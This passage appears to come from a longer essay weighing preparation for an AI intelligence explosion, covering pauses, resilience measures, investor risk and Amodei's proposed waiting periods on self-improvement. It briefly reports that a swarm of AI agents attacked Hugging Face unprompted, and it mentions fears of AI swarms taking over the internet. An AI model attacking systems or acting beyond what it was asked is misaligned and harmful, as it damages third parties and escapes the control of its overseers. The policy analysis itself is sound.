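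They are worse for people who are old or seriously ill, as Bostrom points out, and he argues that putting the worst-off first would favour moving faster. But he counts only people who are alive now. In a note introducing *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on a discussion forum, he says that he set aside the aim of minimizing extinction risk, and that the best timing overall also depends on other factors. Anyone who cares about future generations will think extinction much worse than the same number of separate deaths. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65, calls the paper's position "abhorrent" in *full speed ahead*.

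The deaths from delay also depend on where the wall is. An AI that levelled off near human ability might speed up medicine, but it probably wouldn't give people 1,400 years. The greatest benefits and the greatest dangers would come from the same very powerful AI, and Jones likewise treats them as going together. If delay costs D, but only when an explosion would have come, preparation pays if

p·f·L > C + p·D, or p > C/(f·L − D)

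With the original numbers and a D of 10, the threshold rises from 5% to 10%. If D is 20 or more, delay is never worthwhile, however likely an explosion is. When most of the harm from delay comes from lost cures, both the harm and the benefit of delay shrink as p falls, so whether f·L is larger than D matters more than p, and a low p is not the best argument against slowing down.

A pause could also go wrong in ways that reduce f. Bostrom's examples include pausing too early, which might make people unwilling to pause again when it matters. Development might move to secret or military projects. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances in a sudden jump when it ends. None of these is inevitable, but together they make a badly designed pause a much worse bet than it looks from the original numbers.

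### Measures that help either way

Some preparations would be worthwhile even if AI self-improvement hit a wall early. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that anyone can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe well enough to base policy on it. Instead they recommend resilience, which means acting now to limit the damage from many kinds of harm. Examples include better defences against cyberattacks, rules for reporting incidents, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government.

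If such a measure brings a benefit B whether or not an explosion comes, it pays when

B + p·f·L > C

When B is larger than C, the measure is worthwhile even if p is zero. Better cyber defences may well meet this test, because people already use AI in attacks. Uncertainty like Toby Ord's suggests another reason to choose such measures, since they work in more than one case. In the July 2026 interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he puts transformative AI about a decade away but still finds an explosion credible.

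But resilience doesn't completely avoid the bet. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through society slowly, which gives institutions time to respond. If years of progress arrived in months, a reporting system designed for a slower pace might barely reduce the damage. They oppose some measures that might help more, such as restricting who can build powerful AI, because such restrictions concentrate power in a few organizations and create single points of failure. Whether to adopt those measures anyway depends partly on how likely an explosion is.

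### Powerful AI without an explosion

In the decision table, society is assumed to be safe if the wall comes early. Noah Smith disputed this in November 2026. He expects AI to become better than people in most fields within a fairly small number of years even if progress continues at its present rate. He points out that AI went from being unable to add numbers reliably to solving a problem that human mathematicians had failed to solve in about three years, and that nobody counts this as an intelligence explosion. He doesn't see why an explosion would be more dangerous than progress at this rate, or even easy to tell apart from it.

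He also thinks that slowing progress can't prevent an explosion if one is possible. Halving the pace of progress might delay AI from reaching the necessary level from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037. Only a complete halt would prevent an explosion, and Smith doesn't believe that governments could achieve one. He had already argued in *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth* (Smith, 2026) that humanity now has little control over its destiny.

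Smith's first argument is the stronger one. Even without an explosion, if r were slightly below 1, companies that kept hiring people and buying chips could make AI far more capable than humans. They couldn't if the wall were a ceiling on ability near human level, so the argument applies only to some early walls.

Let M be the loss from powerful AI if there is no explosion and society is unprepared, and suppose the same preparation averts the same share of it. Preparing then pays if

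f · [p·L + (1 − p)·M] > C

With the original numbers, an M of 2 lowers the threshold from 5% to about 3%. If M is above 5, preparing is worthwhile at any value of p. Someone who accepts Smith's forecast and thinks steady progress is at least a tenth as dangerous as an explosion can therefore support the same safeguards without first settling where the wall is.

Speed still matters because a government with ten years to adapt can pass laws, see what goes wrong and change them, but one with a few months can't. Smith says that a few extra years would make little difference in an explosion because safety research would immediately fall behind. That amounts to claiming that f is close to zero, which is as uncertain as the more hopeful estimates.

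### Investors

Some people have already bet heavily. In *'We could hit a wall'* (Guardian, January 2026), Milmo reports a Morgan Stanley estimate that companies will spend $2.9 trillion on data centres by 2028. The profits of large technology companies should cover about half of that, and the rest has to come from other sources, including private lenders and the bond market.

Bengio told the newspaper there was "a clear possibility that we will hit a wall", and that this could cause a financial crash because investors expect AI to keep improving at the current pace. He considered a stall unlikely. Eight months later, he and other researchers asked governments to prepare for an intelligence explosion. The two warnings are compatible because both outcomes could do a lot of damage, and he can warn about an outcome without thinking it is the most likely one.

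People who have never chosen to invest in AI share the risk. Seven technology companies made up more than a third of the value of the S&P 500 share index, up from 20% at the start of the decade, so most pension funds hold a lot of their shares. According to JP Morgan, AI-related businesses accounted for about 15% of safer US corporate debt, a larger share than banks. But the technology analyst Benedict Evans noted that the oil and gas industry spends $600 billion a year on extraction, so the sums being spent on AI are not impossible. He thought AI could transform advertising, search and software without reaching AGI.

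Investors' bets on AI might pay off even if self-improvement hits a wall before an intelligence explosion. David Cahn of the investment firm Sequoia Capital wrote that nothing short of AGI could justify the spending proposed for the next decade. If he is right, investors need AI to reach roughly human level, and their worst case is a wall before that point. They don't need AI to go much further. An AI that could do most office work and then stopped improving might still make its owners very rich.

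### The calls to slow down

Anthropic's chief executive made a different bet in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 12 September 2026). He had become convinced that AI companies needed to improve their models more slowly, for two reasons. First, AI had begun to speed up its own development. METR later concluded that this was happening at Anthropic. Second, in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

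His essay links the phrase "pacing the frontier" to an open letter of that name by employees of AI companies. He proposed three steps:

1. Companies give independent evaluators the same kind of access as their own staff. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, including China.

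Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well. In 2023, he saw little point in the six-month pause that an open letter called for, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones. His reasoning resembles Bostrom's argument for pausing late, though Bostrom means a pause after AGI exists.

Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed the call, and Altman promised to give evaluators the same access, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was right but the details needed work.

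President Trump refused to slow down. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by the blogger Alberto, quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". His refusal looks like a bet that falling behind China would be worse than losing control of AI, not a bet on an early wall, because winning would matter much less if AI were about to stop improving. Amodei shares part of that worry about China. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wants any slowdown to keep the United States and its allies ahead, and wants to restrict sales of advanced chips to China. The Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, also quoted by Alberto, described his proposal as an attempt to hold China back.

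Amodei went further in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he said he thinks the risk depends on how carefully companies build AI and how well governments regulate them. On this view, p and L in the formula are partly a matter of choice. He rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, which is roughly how Jones's model treats it. He still considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but he proposed a law that would include a speed limit on self-improvement, requiring companies to wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait itself, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

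A waiting period lengthens the generation time, so it should matter most when self-improvement is fast. The table adds waiting periods to the earlier example, in which each round of self-improvement makes AI 10% better, and shows the total improvement after a year.

| Length of a round before any waiting | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | about 140-fold | 5.2-fold | 1.7-fold |
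| 6 months | 1.21-fold | 1.19-fold | 1.15-fold |

A 14-day wait adds very little delay if rounds of self-improvement take six months, but it prevents most of the explosion if they take a week. This makes a waiting period an attractive bet for someone who doesn't know when self-improvement will hit a wall.

The real effect would probably be smaller than in the table, because a company could use the wait to put more improvements into each round, and people could keep working with the older models. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. A 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress would delay it by about two weeks. Anthropic is postponing a large training run by six weeks, but in Lifland's model this would delay dangerous AI by only two or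 three days, because other research would continue.

Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, welcomes these measures but thinks they are far too weak. He wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate a slowdown with China. He thinks researchers need many years to learn how to make superintelligence safe, and that America's lead over China is much shorter than that. Lifland and Amodei both take an explosion seriously, but they disagree about how much a year or two would help make superintelligence safe.

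### Betting on growth

An intelligence explosion should eventually make the economy grow much faster, so believers and sceptics could bet publicly on growth, for example on whether the world economy will grow by more than 10% in any year before 2036. Someone who thinks there is a 25% chance of this should in theory accept odds of 3 to 1.

In practice, someone who sincerely expects an explosion might reasonably refuse a bet at 3 to 1. If the explosion made everyone 55 times richer, as in Jones's example with a γ of 1, each extra dollar would be worth only a fifty-fifth as much to the winner, so the fair odds would be 165 to 1. If the explosion killed everyone, the winner would collect nothing.

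One solution is for the sceptic to pay first. In 2017, the economist Bryan Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hadn't ended the world by the start of 2030. The same arrangement would work for a bet on growth. Such bets are hard to interpret, though, because they are also loans, in this case at about 5.5% a year above inflation. Someone who would otherwise have to borrow at a higher rate should take Yudkowsky's side even if they are certain the world won't end.
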